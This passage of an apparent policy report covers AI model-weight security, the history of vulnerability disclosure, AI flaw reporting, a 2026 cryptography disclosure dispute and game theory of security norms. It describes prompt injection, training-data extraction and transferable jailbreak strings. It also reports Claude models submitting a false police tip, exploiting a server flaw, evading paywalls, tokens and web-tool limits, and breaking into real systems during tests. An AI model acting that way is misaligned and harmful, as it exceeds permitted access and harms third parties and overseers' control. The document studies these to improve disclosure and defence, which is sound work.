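The argument is a good reason not to expect security alone to slow the race, but it only weakly supports leaving weights unprotected. The extra investment it predicts may not happen, while a thief who gets the weights can use them.

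### How far protection falls short

If the assessments are right, the leading companies are about two security levels below what they would need to withstand a state's highest-priority operations, and those two levels include most of the measures that take a long time to implement.

The timing is a problem even if the SL5 Task Force succeeds. Thiergart and colleagues set a target of 2028 or 2029 for level 5, but they also cite OpenAI, which expects to have automated researchers by 2028. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, companies on the current path will likely automate AI research before they reach level 5. The models that do this research would be among the most valuable to steal.

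Companies may also be unwilling to pay. Ladish guessed that level 5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent that much alone would fall behind competitors that didn't. Ladish thought commercial incentives were enough for level 3, or perhaps level 4 at some companies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* likewise argues that market forces alone won't solve the problem, and *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) calls for the federal government to treat these companies' security as its own responsibility.

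Governments could help with background checks and with testing, since their hackers are better than any a company can hire. But governments are not reliably good at defence. Ladish notes that Chinese hackers stole 22 million records from the US government's files on its employees, including security clearance applications.

Nobody yet knows what level 5 would cost, or whether it could work for a model that serves the public. IAPS proposes a small trial of secure model serving to find out. Companies can ask chip makers for better isolation, or leave room for shielding in new buildings, without waiting for the results. A data centre planned without these features in 2027 may still be in use in 2029, when it could hold the model the company most wants to protect.

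## Sharing information about flaws, attacks and incidents

AI developers share suppliers, software and attackers, so they can't secure their weights and agents entirely on their own. A contractor's access reportedly let outsiders reach Claude Mythos Preview. If that contractor also worked for other AI companies, those companies needed to know the same day.

"Information sharing" can mean three things. A researcher who tells a company that its remote-support software can't handle names longer than 100 bytes is disclosing a flaw. A bank that sees someone attacking its login page and sends the attacker's network address to other banks is sharing news of an attack. A hospital that tells patients a thief has copied their records is reporting an incident.

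| What someone shares | Who needs it | How soon | What it can cost the sharer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw | Whoever can fix it, then everyone who has to install the fix | Before attackers find it | Legal threats from the vendor |
| News of an attack | Other likely targets | Within hours, since attackers change their methods | Lawsuits over customers' data, and free help for competitors |
| An incident | The people it harmed, and anyone who could prevent the next one | In time for them to protect themselves | Embarrassment, fines and lost customers |

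Keeping a flaw private for a few weeks may protect customers while the company writes a patch, but the same delay in disclosing a theft of patient records only leaves the patients exposed.

### From secrecy to deadlines

In November 1988, a self-copying program called the Morris worm jammed thousands of computers on the early internet. DARPA responded by funding CERT/CC, which took reports of flaws, passed them to vendors in confidence, and published a warning once a fix existed, but nothing forced vendors to fix the flaws quickly. Schneier recalled in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007) that companies used to treat flaws as a public relations problem and ignore or threaten the people who reported them.

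Researchers who had lost patience began to publish everything they found, sometimes with a working exploit. The Bugtraq mailing list, founded in 1993, became the main place to do this. Full disclosure let system owners protect themselves immediately, for example by switching off the faulty feature, and it embarrassed vendors into writing patches. But attackers could use the same details. After several damaging worms in 2001, Scott Culp of Microsoft complained in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* that researchers were handing out blueprints for such worms.

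Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately to whoever can fix it, then publishes after an agreed time even if there is still no patch. CERT/CC adopted a limit of 45 days in 2000. Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014 to find flaws in widely used software, chose 90 days.

In January 2015 Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch. Microsoft, which had asked Google to wait, called this a "gotcha". The next month Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors about to release a fix. Since 2021 it has also usually waited 30 days after a patch before publishing the details, to give customers time to install the patch.

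### How much publication speeds up vendors

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to measure how publishing a flaw affects when vendors patch it. Publication raised a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source developers were faster than companies that kept their code private.

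If a vendor has a 1% chance of finishing a patch each day, the average wait is 100 days. If immediate publication raises that chance to 2.5%, the average wait falls to 40 days, but during that time any attacker can know about the flaw and nobody has a patch. Ignoring attacks after the patch is released, immediate publication reduces the number of attacks only if attacks on the secret flaw would have been more than 40% as frequent as attacks on the public one.

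A deadline can produce much of the speed without those 40 days, because the vendor hurries to patch the flaw before publication. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this mathematically. A vendor left to itself typically patches later than would be best for society, because its customers bear much of the harm. Whoever sets the disclosure policy can correct this by shortening the deadline.

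Project Zero's record is consistent with the model. *A Walk through Project Zero Metrics* (Schoen, 2022) found that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws Project Zero reported in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. There was no comparison group without a deadline. Few vendors would ignore a report from Google anyway, so a lone researcher might not get the same response.

Publication can increase attacks even when the patch is ready. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied attacks on decoy computers in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* When a vendor patched a flaw that nobody had published, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. The disclosure deadline gets slow vendors to release patches, but it does little to get customers to install them sooner.

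### Why companies keep quiet about attacks

A company that reports a flaw in someone else's product may get a better product, but it gains much less from telling competitors about an attack on itself. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn showed that firms that share what they learn can each reach the same level of security for less money. But each firm would prefer to use the others' information and withhold its own, so the arrangement tends to collapse without some further incentive.

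For example, two banks could each warn the other about attacks. Sending the warnings costs a bank $100,000 a year in lawyers and staff time, and receiving them saves it $300,000. If both share, each gains $200,000. But whatever the other bank does, each saves $100,000 by keeping quiet, so both may keep quiet and gain nothing.

Industries have tried to change these incentives with sharing centres, which grew out of a 1998 presidential directive. Banks opened theirs in 1999. Members report what they have seen, and the centre can remove their names before passing the reports on, so they risk less by sharing. A centre can also expel members who use others' reports but never share their own. The centre for US state and local governments, which CIS runs, lost its federal funding in September 2025 and began charging for membership. Small towns with no security staff probably need its warnings most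 and can least afford the fee.

Laws can also reduce the legal risk of sharing. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack, and lets competitors do so without breaking antitrust law. People often call it CISA 2015, though it is separate from the agency CISA. On December 8, Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that the act had lapsed a handful of times in two years and would expire again on December 11 unless Congress acted. A House bill to fund the government until March 19 includes an extension.

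Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has insisted that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Banks and utilities want the protections to last through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Their lawyers have good reason to want this, because a company that has to check whether the law is still in force before sending a warning will send it late.

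The CVE catalogue also has less stable support than its importance would suggest. In April 2025, CISA kept it running with a last-minute contract extension of 11 months. The catalogue continued after that, but its entries now get less attention from NIST, which used to add details such as severity and affected products to nearly all of them and now does so only for the flaws it considers most dangerous. The hospital technicians with 500 fixes a month to sort therefore have less information to work with.

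### Reporting flaws in AI systems

Some AI flaws fit these arrangements well. In 2025 researchers found that an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's data without anyone clicking anything. They told Microsoft, which fixed the problem on its own servers, and the flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-32711.

Others fit less well. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while it began to output text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published exactly 90 days later. In that time, OpenAI could block requests to repeat a word forever, but it could not remove the vulnerability, because the model would still have memorised the text and someone might find another way to get it out.

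Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed a fuller system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It would include a standard form for reporting AI flaws, a programme at every developer to accept reports about safety as well as security, and a way to pass each report to everyone the flaw affects. They also called for legal protection for researchers, because testing a model for dangerous behaviour often breaks the developer's terms of use.

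A standard form matters more for AI than for ordinary software because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. If a jailbreak works three times in ten, a developer who tries it once will probably see a refusal and close the report. The form therefore has to include the exact version of the model and roughly how often the attack succeeds. The main difficulty with a wider programme is volume. Millions of people see a model produce something it shouldn't, and a developer that invites them all to report it will need a way to find the few reports that matter.

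Sharing reports of attacks matters because one attack can work on many models, so a researcher who reports it to only one company leaves the others unprotected. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed strings of odd-looking text that broke small open models, then tried them on closed ones. The strings worked on about two thirds of the harmful requests to Google's PaLM 2, but only about 2% of those to Claude 2.

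In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading American developers, announced that all its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The members then were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. With only six companies, each can notice if another never contributes, which makes free riding harder than in an industry with thousands of firms. But they also compete more directly than most banks do, and outsiders can't easily tell how much they share. Moonshot, whose open models now rival the members' models at hacking, was not a member.

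The US sharing law may not cover everything AI developers would want to exchange. It was written for computer systems, and protects information about ways of defeating a security control, including tricking a legitimate user into helping. This seems to describe prompt injection, if an AI agent counts as a user. The law seems less likely to cover a warning that a new model has become good at designing biological viruses.

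### A flaw in many products with no fix

Coordinated disclosure assumes that someone can write a patch, but computer security has faced exceptions before. In June 2017 Project Zero told Intel and other chip makers about Spectre, a flaw in how most modern processors guess what a program will do next. Nobody could recall all the chips, so the companies spent seven months preparing partial fixes in software. The news got out in January 2018, six days before the planned announcement, after outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux.

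A flaw gets harder to keep secret as more organisations learn about it. If each has an independent 2% chance of leaking the news before the agreed disclosure date, the chance that at least one will leak it is about 11% with six organisations and about 64% with 50. Thousands of companies build products on language models, so nobody could tell them all about a flaw that affects every model and expect it to stay secret.

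Prompt injection was a flaw of this kind, and people were right to publish it. There was no patch to wait for, but a company that knew about the flaw could keep its agent away from the bank account. Publishing a jailbreak that gets detailed help with a biological weapon from every leading model would be different, because the few people who want such help could use it immediately and ordinary users could do nothing with it. The finder should tell the developers, and probably the government, and publish the details only once they no longer work, which may never happen for open-weight models.

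### A head start for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview before the public. They could then search their own software for flaws, instead of Anthropic reporting flaws one at a time. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access.

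The model could find very old flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years (Anthropic, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's Cybersecurity Capabilities*, 2026). That flaw was therefore present for most or all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and the people who read the code professionally had missed it the whole time.

When Anthropic announced the model, fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found were fully patched. To prove that it had found unpatched flaws without revealing them, it published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports. Nobody can reconstruct a report from its fingerprint, but anyone who later receives the report can recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches. Anthropic promised to release these reports within 135 days of telling the software's developers about the flaws.

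A disclosure deadline works badly when flaws are reported faster than maintainers can fix them. A volunteer who can fix two flaws a week will fix about 26 in 90 days. If an AI company reports 200 at once under a strict 90-day deadline, the other 174 or so would become public without a patch. The company could report them more slowly, most dangerous first, but it would then hold a stock of unpatched flaws that thieves would want. Sending a tested patch with each report would help more.

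How useful the head start was depends on how long it lasted. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with comparable hacking abilities, on November 4, so defenders had at most about seven months before attackers could download something similar. Apple or Microsoft can fix a great deal in that time, but a hospital that buys its software benefits only if its suppliers took part and it has installed their patches. A private company chose who would be protected first, and although its choices seem sensible, the organisations it left out had no say.

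### Closing public code

In early May 2026 NHS England, which runs the health service in England, responded to reports of vulnerabilities found through Project Glasswing by telling its staff to remove public access to hundreds of code repositories. OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026), written by two critics of the decision, gives estimates from nearly 200 to over 850 closed repositories, depending on the source. Over 2,000 people signed a petition against the closures within days.

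On May 14 the Government Digital Service and the UK's technology department published guidance saying that public code should stay open by default. It asks public bodies to meet a minimum standard before publishing, including a named owner for each repository, a way to report flaws, and no passwords in the code. OpenSSF's critics read the guidance as a direct rebuttal to NHS England, though it doesn't name the organisation.

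NHS England had reason to worry, because an attacker with an AI model can search hundreds of public repositories in an afternoon, and flaws in a program are usually easier to find with its source code. But independent researchers had already archived the code, so attackers could still get the versions in which the model had found flaws. Closing the repositories mostly kept out people who might have helped to fix those flaws. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against this reliance on secrecy in 1975.

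Closing a repository can protect code written afterwards, because no archive has a copy of it. It can also hide a security fix until the fix is in use. NHS England could keep a fix hidden until it is in use without closing its repositories, at least for services it runs itself, by installing each fix first and publishing the change a day later. Closing a repository for a week while its owners fix a known flaw, or remove a password someone left in it, would also be reasonable. Closing it with no end date gives the owners less reason to do that work.

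### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

A weakness in an encryption method is even harder to disclose. Nobody owns the method, so there is no vendor to tell. Every browser, bank and phone that uses it is affected, and the only fix may be to replace the method in all of them. AI models began to find such weaknesses in 2026, and Anthropic released its results in different ways.

| Finding | What the company did | Possible harm |
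|---|---|---|
| Attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the AES cipher | Published in July | None to systems in use |
| A quantum attack on two new encryption standards | Showed it to outside cryptographers and the government, then published on November 30 | None for now, since it would need an impossibly large quantum computer |
| Weaknesses in some of the encryption that now protects the internet | Told the government, and withheld the methods | Unknown to outsiders |

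*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the July attacks. The November attack would take many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). Even so, it followed two weeks of rumours, including false claims that AI had broken RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods.

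OpenAI also made discoveries of the third kind. In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) wrote that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They wrote that they saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027.

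The dispute is about whether the cryptography research should continue. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to stop and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also describes a request to pause, and reports that it was unclear whether every company had complied. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

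On December 8 the NSA denied that it was slowing AI down, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. But it did not say whether it had asked for a pause, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*.

The best reason to pause the research is to avoid producing work that could be stolen. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal it. A mathematical attack may fit on a few pages, so a cap on outgoing data wouldn't slow its theft. The outside assessments of both companies' security don't suggest that they could keep such a document from a determined government.

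Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, disagrees. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies, and that slowing honest research would leave others free to find the same things. The argument is a good one, even though she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which cite her article, have their own reasons to want to continue. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third could too, although they haven't said whether they found the same ones.

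Timing is also a reason against a long pause. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that in June President Trump ordered federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum encryption by 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 2031, and gave them until 2035 for the rest. Chinese developers are only months behind American ones, though they may have less computing power for a problem like this. A pause might therefore delay an attack by only months, while defenders need years to move their systems.

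Some data is at risk even before an attack exists, because spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as a simple rule. If data must stay secret for x years, moving to new encryption will take y years, and an attack will be possible in z years, some of the data is in danger whenever

x + y > z.

If a hospital's records have to stay secret for ten years and the hospital needs four years to change its encryption, the records are safe only if no attack can break the old encryption within the next 14 years. If the hospital finishes the change in one year, the old encryption only has to hold for 11. Research showing that such an attack could come sooner than expected doesn't create the danger, and it may lead the hospital to change its encryption faster.

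So the more defensible policy is to continue the research with very few people and good security, and to warn the public without publishing the methods, although outsiders then can't check the warning. On December 2 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to switch quickly. The NSA also published a list of cryptographic methods for operators of its most sensitive systems to remove, but didn't say whether any were weaker than before.

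The companies could reduce the confusion by letting a few independent cryptographers examine the unpublished results and confirm how serious they are, as Anthropic did before releasing the November attack. The companies could also publish fingerprints of the results, as Anthropic did with Mythos's flaws. Neither step would help an attacker much.

### Flaws that governments keep

The NSA protects American communications and also breaks into foreign ones, often by exploiting flaws in software that Americans also use. A government that receives a report of a flaw may therefore prefer to exploit the flaw rather than fix it.

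The best-known example is EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows that the NSA used for more than five years. The NSA warned Microsoft after learning that the exploit might have been stolen, and Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. In May, criminals used it in WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts, according to the UK's National Audit Office. The hospitals had two months to install the patch before the attack, but they would have had years if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it.

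The risk of keeping a flaw secret depends on how often other people find the same one, a rate Rescorla also needed to know. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND, 2017) studied about 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered 5.7% of the flaws in a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public records of flaws in browsers and phones and estimated 15% to 20% a year. Over five years, the lower figure gives about a 25% chance that someone else finds a given flaw, and the higher ones give 56% to 67%. These figures predate AI that can search for flaws, so the chance is probably higher now.

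The US has a formal process in which several agencies weigh whether to disclose each flaw. Its 2017 charter favours disclosure in most cases, but the decisions are secret and there are exceptions, such as flaws that a foreign partner has shared on condition of secrecy. Chinese rules in force since 2021 require vendors to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within 48 hours of learning of them, usually before a patch exists.

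In December 2026 the NSA publicly urged a faster move to encryption without the reported weaknesses. Its foreign targets can follow the same advice, so the agency doesn't seem to have been hoarding the weaknesses. But if AI companies must take their most dangerous findings to an intelligence agency first, that agency has an advantage over everyone else while the findings stay secret. A company could reduce this advantage by reporting to a civilian agency at the same time, and by setting a date after which it will at least tell other defenders what to replace.

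### Incidents that come to light months later

AI companies have reported several incidents involving their own models, usually well after the events. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. The site filtered it out as spam before any detective read it, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). Anthropic told the police on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), at least 68 days after the model submitted the tip. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes the department's anger at the delay.

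Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). According to the report, Claude had also run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to government agencies. Anthropic judged the harm minimal. It left out the organisations' names because they had asked it to and because naming them might expose flaws in their systems.

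That exception is reasonable, and it shows how the duty to report an incident can conflict with the need to keep a flaw private. But it doesn't explain the delay in telling the police. If a detective had acted on the tip, a false lead could have wasted weeks or brought an innocent person under suspicion. A company needs to tell the people affected by an incident as soon as it knows, even if the public report takes longer.

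Companies often don't know that an incident has happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) looked for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. Researchers found a fourth, from January, only in August, because the first search had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. They then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found nothing else as serious.

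Searching that much text was necessary partly because nobody had a reliable list of which tests could reach the internet. If every test had been required to connect through one gateway that recorded each outside address, the company could have checked those records the same day. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations, and it could build such a gateway before restoring access.

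Companies also need a reason to report incidents that nobody else would have noticed. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to send confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. AI developers have no equivalent incentive. Anthropic got angry headlines after it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found, whereas a company that never searched would have had nothing to report.

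## Can the norm take hold among AI developers?

Like reporting incidents, building in security can leave a developer worse off, because much of the benefit goes to other people. A norm could help by leading others to trust careless developers less or stop cooperating with them.

### Four meetings

The proposal grew out of four meetings of AI researchers, security experts and policy specialists between 2017 and 2019. The participants recommended most of the parts of a security norm but did not recommend the norm itself.

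The first meeting, in Oxford in February 2017, led to the *Malicious Use* report a year later. Brundage and colleagues asked policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and asked researchers to let the risk of misuse influence their "research priorities and norms". They also wanted the AI community to adopt best practices from fields such as computer security, and to bring more kinds of experts into the discussion. They considered red teaming clearly valuable, but listed mathematical proof, confidential reporting of AI flaws and chips that prevent copying only as subjects for research.

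They also called for a culture of responsibility, supported by education, ethical standards and protection for whistleblowers. But they left out the main obstacle to a norm, a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups. They thought this danger was urgent but outside their scope.

The Foresight Institute held the other three meetings in San Francisco. After the one in August 2017, Duettmann and colleagues called for cybersecurity to be recognised as "an integral part of AGI safety". Most of their suggestions were for governments and funders. They proposed contests that reward hackers for defensive work, and wanted the NSA to tell vendors privately about the flaws it had collected, then publish any still unfixed after a deadline. They also recommended methods that engineers already knew, such as capability-based security and the seL4 microkernel.

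In 2018 Duettmann and colleagues went further and recommended moving the relevant computer systems to new security architectures. They suggested giving the NSA 12 years to disclose its zero-days, which is far more lenient than Project Zero's 90-day deadline. They advised private developers to signal cooperation through public statements, joint research and leading by example. They also thought presenting "AI safety" as "AI security" would make journals and conferences more interested in it.

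At the 2019 meeting where Alan Karp gave the talk on least privilege, a separate session discussed how a research community changes its norms, though it focused on the publication of risky research. Duettmann and colleagues reported two ways to get researchers to write about the risks of their work. Journals and funders could reject papers and applications that left them out, or other researchers could show approval or disapproval. Duettmann and colleagues worried that, either way, researchers might write about risks only as a formality.

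A norm of security by design combines ideas from the two sessions. Developers would build in least privilege, and the researchers would enforce the norm through their approval or disapproval. The 2019 participants didn't connect these ideas, so they didn't ask whether companies in a race would care about their rivals' disapproval.

### What makes a rule a norm

According to an influential definition in the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006), a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know it and prefer to follow it under certain conditions. Their preference depends on believing that enough others follow the rule, and that enough others think they ought to follow it too and may punish them if they don't.

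Suppose a developer encrypts its model weights to prevent theft. It would do this whatever other companies did, so Bicchieri would call it a custom, not a norm. If the developer also lets outsiders inspect its security, mainly because its competitors do and would think badly of it for refusing, it is following a norm. It might stop the inspections if it learned that two competitors had quietly dropped theirs.

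People often use "norm" loosely for other kinds of rule.

| Rule | What it is | What happens to someone who ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | A public promise | Embarrassment, if anybody checks |
| Standard | A written description of how to do something | Nothing, unless a customer, contract or law requires it |
| Law | A rule the state enforces | A fine or prosecution |
| Norm | An expectation that members of a group have of one another | Disapproval, and perhaps a loss of trust or cooperation |

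Standards and pledges can help create a norm. A standard can define what the norm requires, and signers can learn from a pledge what the others intend to do. But companies can sign a pledge without believing that the others will keep it. Coordinated disclosure is a norm in the full sense, since most researchers who wait 90 days before publishing a flaw have no legal duty to do so.

Experiments suggest that people are influenced more by what others do than by what others approve of. In *Do the Right Thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) told people what earlier participants had done or thought right, then had them divide money with a stranger. When the two conflicted, people mostly followed what the others had done. Companies deciding how to spend millions may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to rely on statements of principle.

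### Why markets supply too little security

Customers usually can't tell which developers are secure, so they don't reliably reward security. If they did, a norm would be unnecessary. The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in 1970, with used cars as his example, and Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, applied the idea to software in 2001.

Suppose a secure AI agent costs its developer $10 a month more per customer than an insecure one, and customers would pay $30 a month more for it. If half the agents are secure and customers can't tell which, they will pay only about $15 extra for any of them. Both kinds then sell at the same price, so developers of insecure agents keep $10 more per customer, and other developers start to neglect security too. Once only a fifth of the agents are secure, customers will pay just $6 extra, which is less than the $10 that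 security costs.

Customers can ask for evidence. In August 2026 more than 200 companies signed a letter about improving cyber defence in the age of AI. It endorsed measuring coverage, how quickly attacks are contained, and whether fixes work. *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026), an opinion piece, notes that the letter sets no binding targets and argues that business customers should enforce the measures by asking their suppliers about them. A bank can do this more easily than an individual who pays $20 a month for an AI assistant.

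Markets also supply too little security because other people bear much of the loss. LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, is an unusually candid example. In April 2026, the day after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a forum administrator published *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*. The post explains that a small team runs the site and often chooses speed over security, which the administrator considers a reasonable trade-off. It adds that LessWrong is not a high-value target and that the team had no immediate plans to change anything, though it might audit its code if audits became cheaper.

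This can be rational for the team and still bad overall. Suppose an audit costs $100,000 and would prevent a breach that has a 5% chance of happening this year. If the breach would cost the team $200,000, the audit saves the team an expected $10,000, so it isn't worth the money to them. But if the breach would also cost users $3 million, the audit saves the team and users an expected $160,000 combined, which is more than it costs.

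One commenter, gwern, thought the team was too complacent, because some users had gone on to important jobs and attackers could misuse even innocent messages. He suggested emailing users their old private messages and then deleting the messages from the site. A team member replied that this would annoy users, and put the chance of someone publishing the messages below 5%. According to the post, reliably deleting user data in general would take many months of engineering, because the site's features depend on nearly all of it. This would have been easier to build in when LessWrong was first designing its database.

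The post does tell users not to keep anything sensitive on the site, which lets them limit their own losses. But people who might be harmed by the theft of a powerful model can't protect themselves by using a different website.

In 2017 Duettmann and colleagues blamed poor security on an environment that was not "hostile enough", since companies could succeed even with systems that couldn't be secured. They hoped that cryptocurrencies would do better, because thieves attack them constantly and victims usually can't recover their money, so insecure systems would fail early and leave only strong ones. But in February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which borrowed to cover the loss and stayed open. Frequent attacks give companies a reason to improve their security, but a company that can survive its losses may still decide that improvement costs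 too much.

### A game between two developers

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has said that developers should avoid a "harmful race to the finish where corner-cutting starts happening" (Duettmann et al., 2019). A simple game shows why two developers might cut corners even if both would prefer not to.

Suppose two developers each choose whether to do the security work, with invented payoffs. If both do it, each gets 7. If only one skips it, that developer reaches the market first and gets 14, while the careful one gets 3. If both skip it, neither gains a lead, both suffer more thefts, and each gets 5. The table also shows the payoffs when a developer that skips the work loses 8.

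| Choices | No penalty | Penalty from careful peers | Penalty from a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both secure | 7 and 7 | 7 and 7 | 7 and 7 |
| One secures, the other skips | 3 and 14 | 3 and 6 | 3 and 6 |
| Both skip | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | −3 and −3 |

Without a penalty, a developer does better by skipping security work, whatever its rival does. It gets 14 instead of 7 if the rival does the work, and 5 instead of 3 if the rival skips it. Both therefore skip it and get 5 each, although they would have got 7 each if both had done it.

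Now suppose that careful developers penalise careless ones, for example by no longer warning them about attacks. A developer with a careful rival gets only 14 − 8 = 6 by skipping the work, so it prefers to do the work and get 7. But if the rival is careless, nobody imposes the penalty, and a developer still gets 5 by skipping the work and only 3 by doing it. Two outcomes are therefore stable, both developers being careful and both being careless, because in either one neither developer gains by changing its behaviour alone.

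A law can impose the penalty even when everyone is careless. A developer with a careless rival then gets −3 for skipping the security work and 3 for doing it. Doing the work is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so the only stable outcome is the one in which everyone is careful.

If the penalty comes from peers, each developer has to guess what the other will do. Let q be the probability that the rival does the security work. The expected payoffs are

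securing: 7q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 4q
skipping: 6q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + q

Securing is better only if q, the probability that the rival also secures its system, is greater than two thirds. A developer that thinks this probability is one half will skip the work, even if it would willingly do it if it expected its rival to do the same. This matches Bicchieri's first condition, that people follow a norm only if they believe enough others do.

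Peers also have to notice when a developer is careless. If they catch it only half the time, the expected penalty falls from 8 to 4, and a careless developer facing a careful rival has an expected payoff of 10. Peers would need to catch carelessness more than seven times in eight for the penalty to deter it.

Punishing a rival can also hurt the developer that does it. A developer that stops exchanging warnings with a rival loses the rival's warnings too, and competitors who agree to shut out another company may break antitrust law. The penalty may therefore have to come from employees who leave, researchers who refuse to collaborate or customers who buy elsewhere.

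The payoffs cover only the two developers. Without a penalty, their combined payoff is highest, at 17, when exactly one of them skips the work, so over several years they might do best by taking turns skipping it. The people harmed by stolen models would not benefit from that arrangement, which is a reason not to leave the rules entirely to the companies.

### Microsoft's change of course, twice

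In 2001 the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through Microsoft's web server software, and the research firm Gartner advised affected businesses to look for alternatives. In January 2002 Bill Gates told employees in a memo that security now came before new features. Within weeks, about 8,500 people working on Windows stopped ordinary development to take security training and review their code. The work took around two months and reportedly cost $100 million.

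The results came slowly. In August 2003 the Blaster worm exploited a flaw that the review had missed. In 2004 Microsoft required its main products to follow a set of security practices, including threat modelling. Microsoft's Jeff Jones later counted 66 flaws disclosed in the first year of Windows Vista, compared with 119 in the first year of Windows XP. Microsoft was judging its own work, and Vista had fewer users at first, which may have made it less attractive to attackers. But people were also searching harder for flaws by 2007, so the real improvement could have been larger.

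This was mostly the decision of one powerful company whose customers had threatened to leave. Microsoft didn't need to believe that its rivals would do the same, and it was dominant enough to survive a two-month delay. Its methods spread afterwards. It published them, and in 2007 it helped found SAFECode, the industry group behind the *Secure by Design* guide.

The change didn't last. In 2023 hackers linked to China got into email accounts at 22 organisations through Microsoft's cloud service, and in 2024 a US government review board concluded that the company's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft then promised again to put security first, and tied part of its senior executives' pay to it. Its leaders now report that the new effort is working, according to Geller (2026), in *Accountability, oversight and AI*, but the company also made real progress for several years after 2002. A company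 can lose a habit when its leaders and priorities change. Under a norm, other companies' expectations are supposed to prevent that, but they evidently weren't strong enough in Microsoft's case.

### Warnings in the address bar

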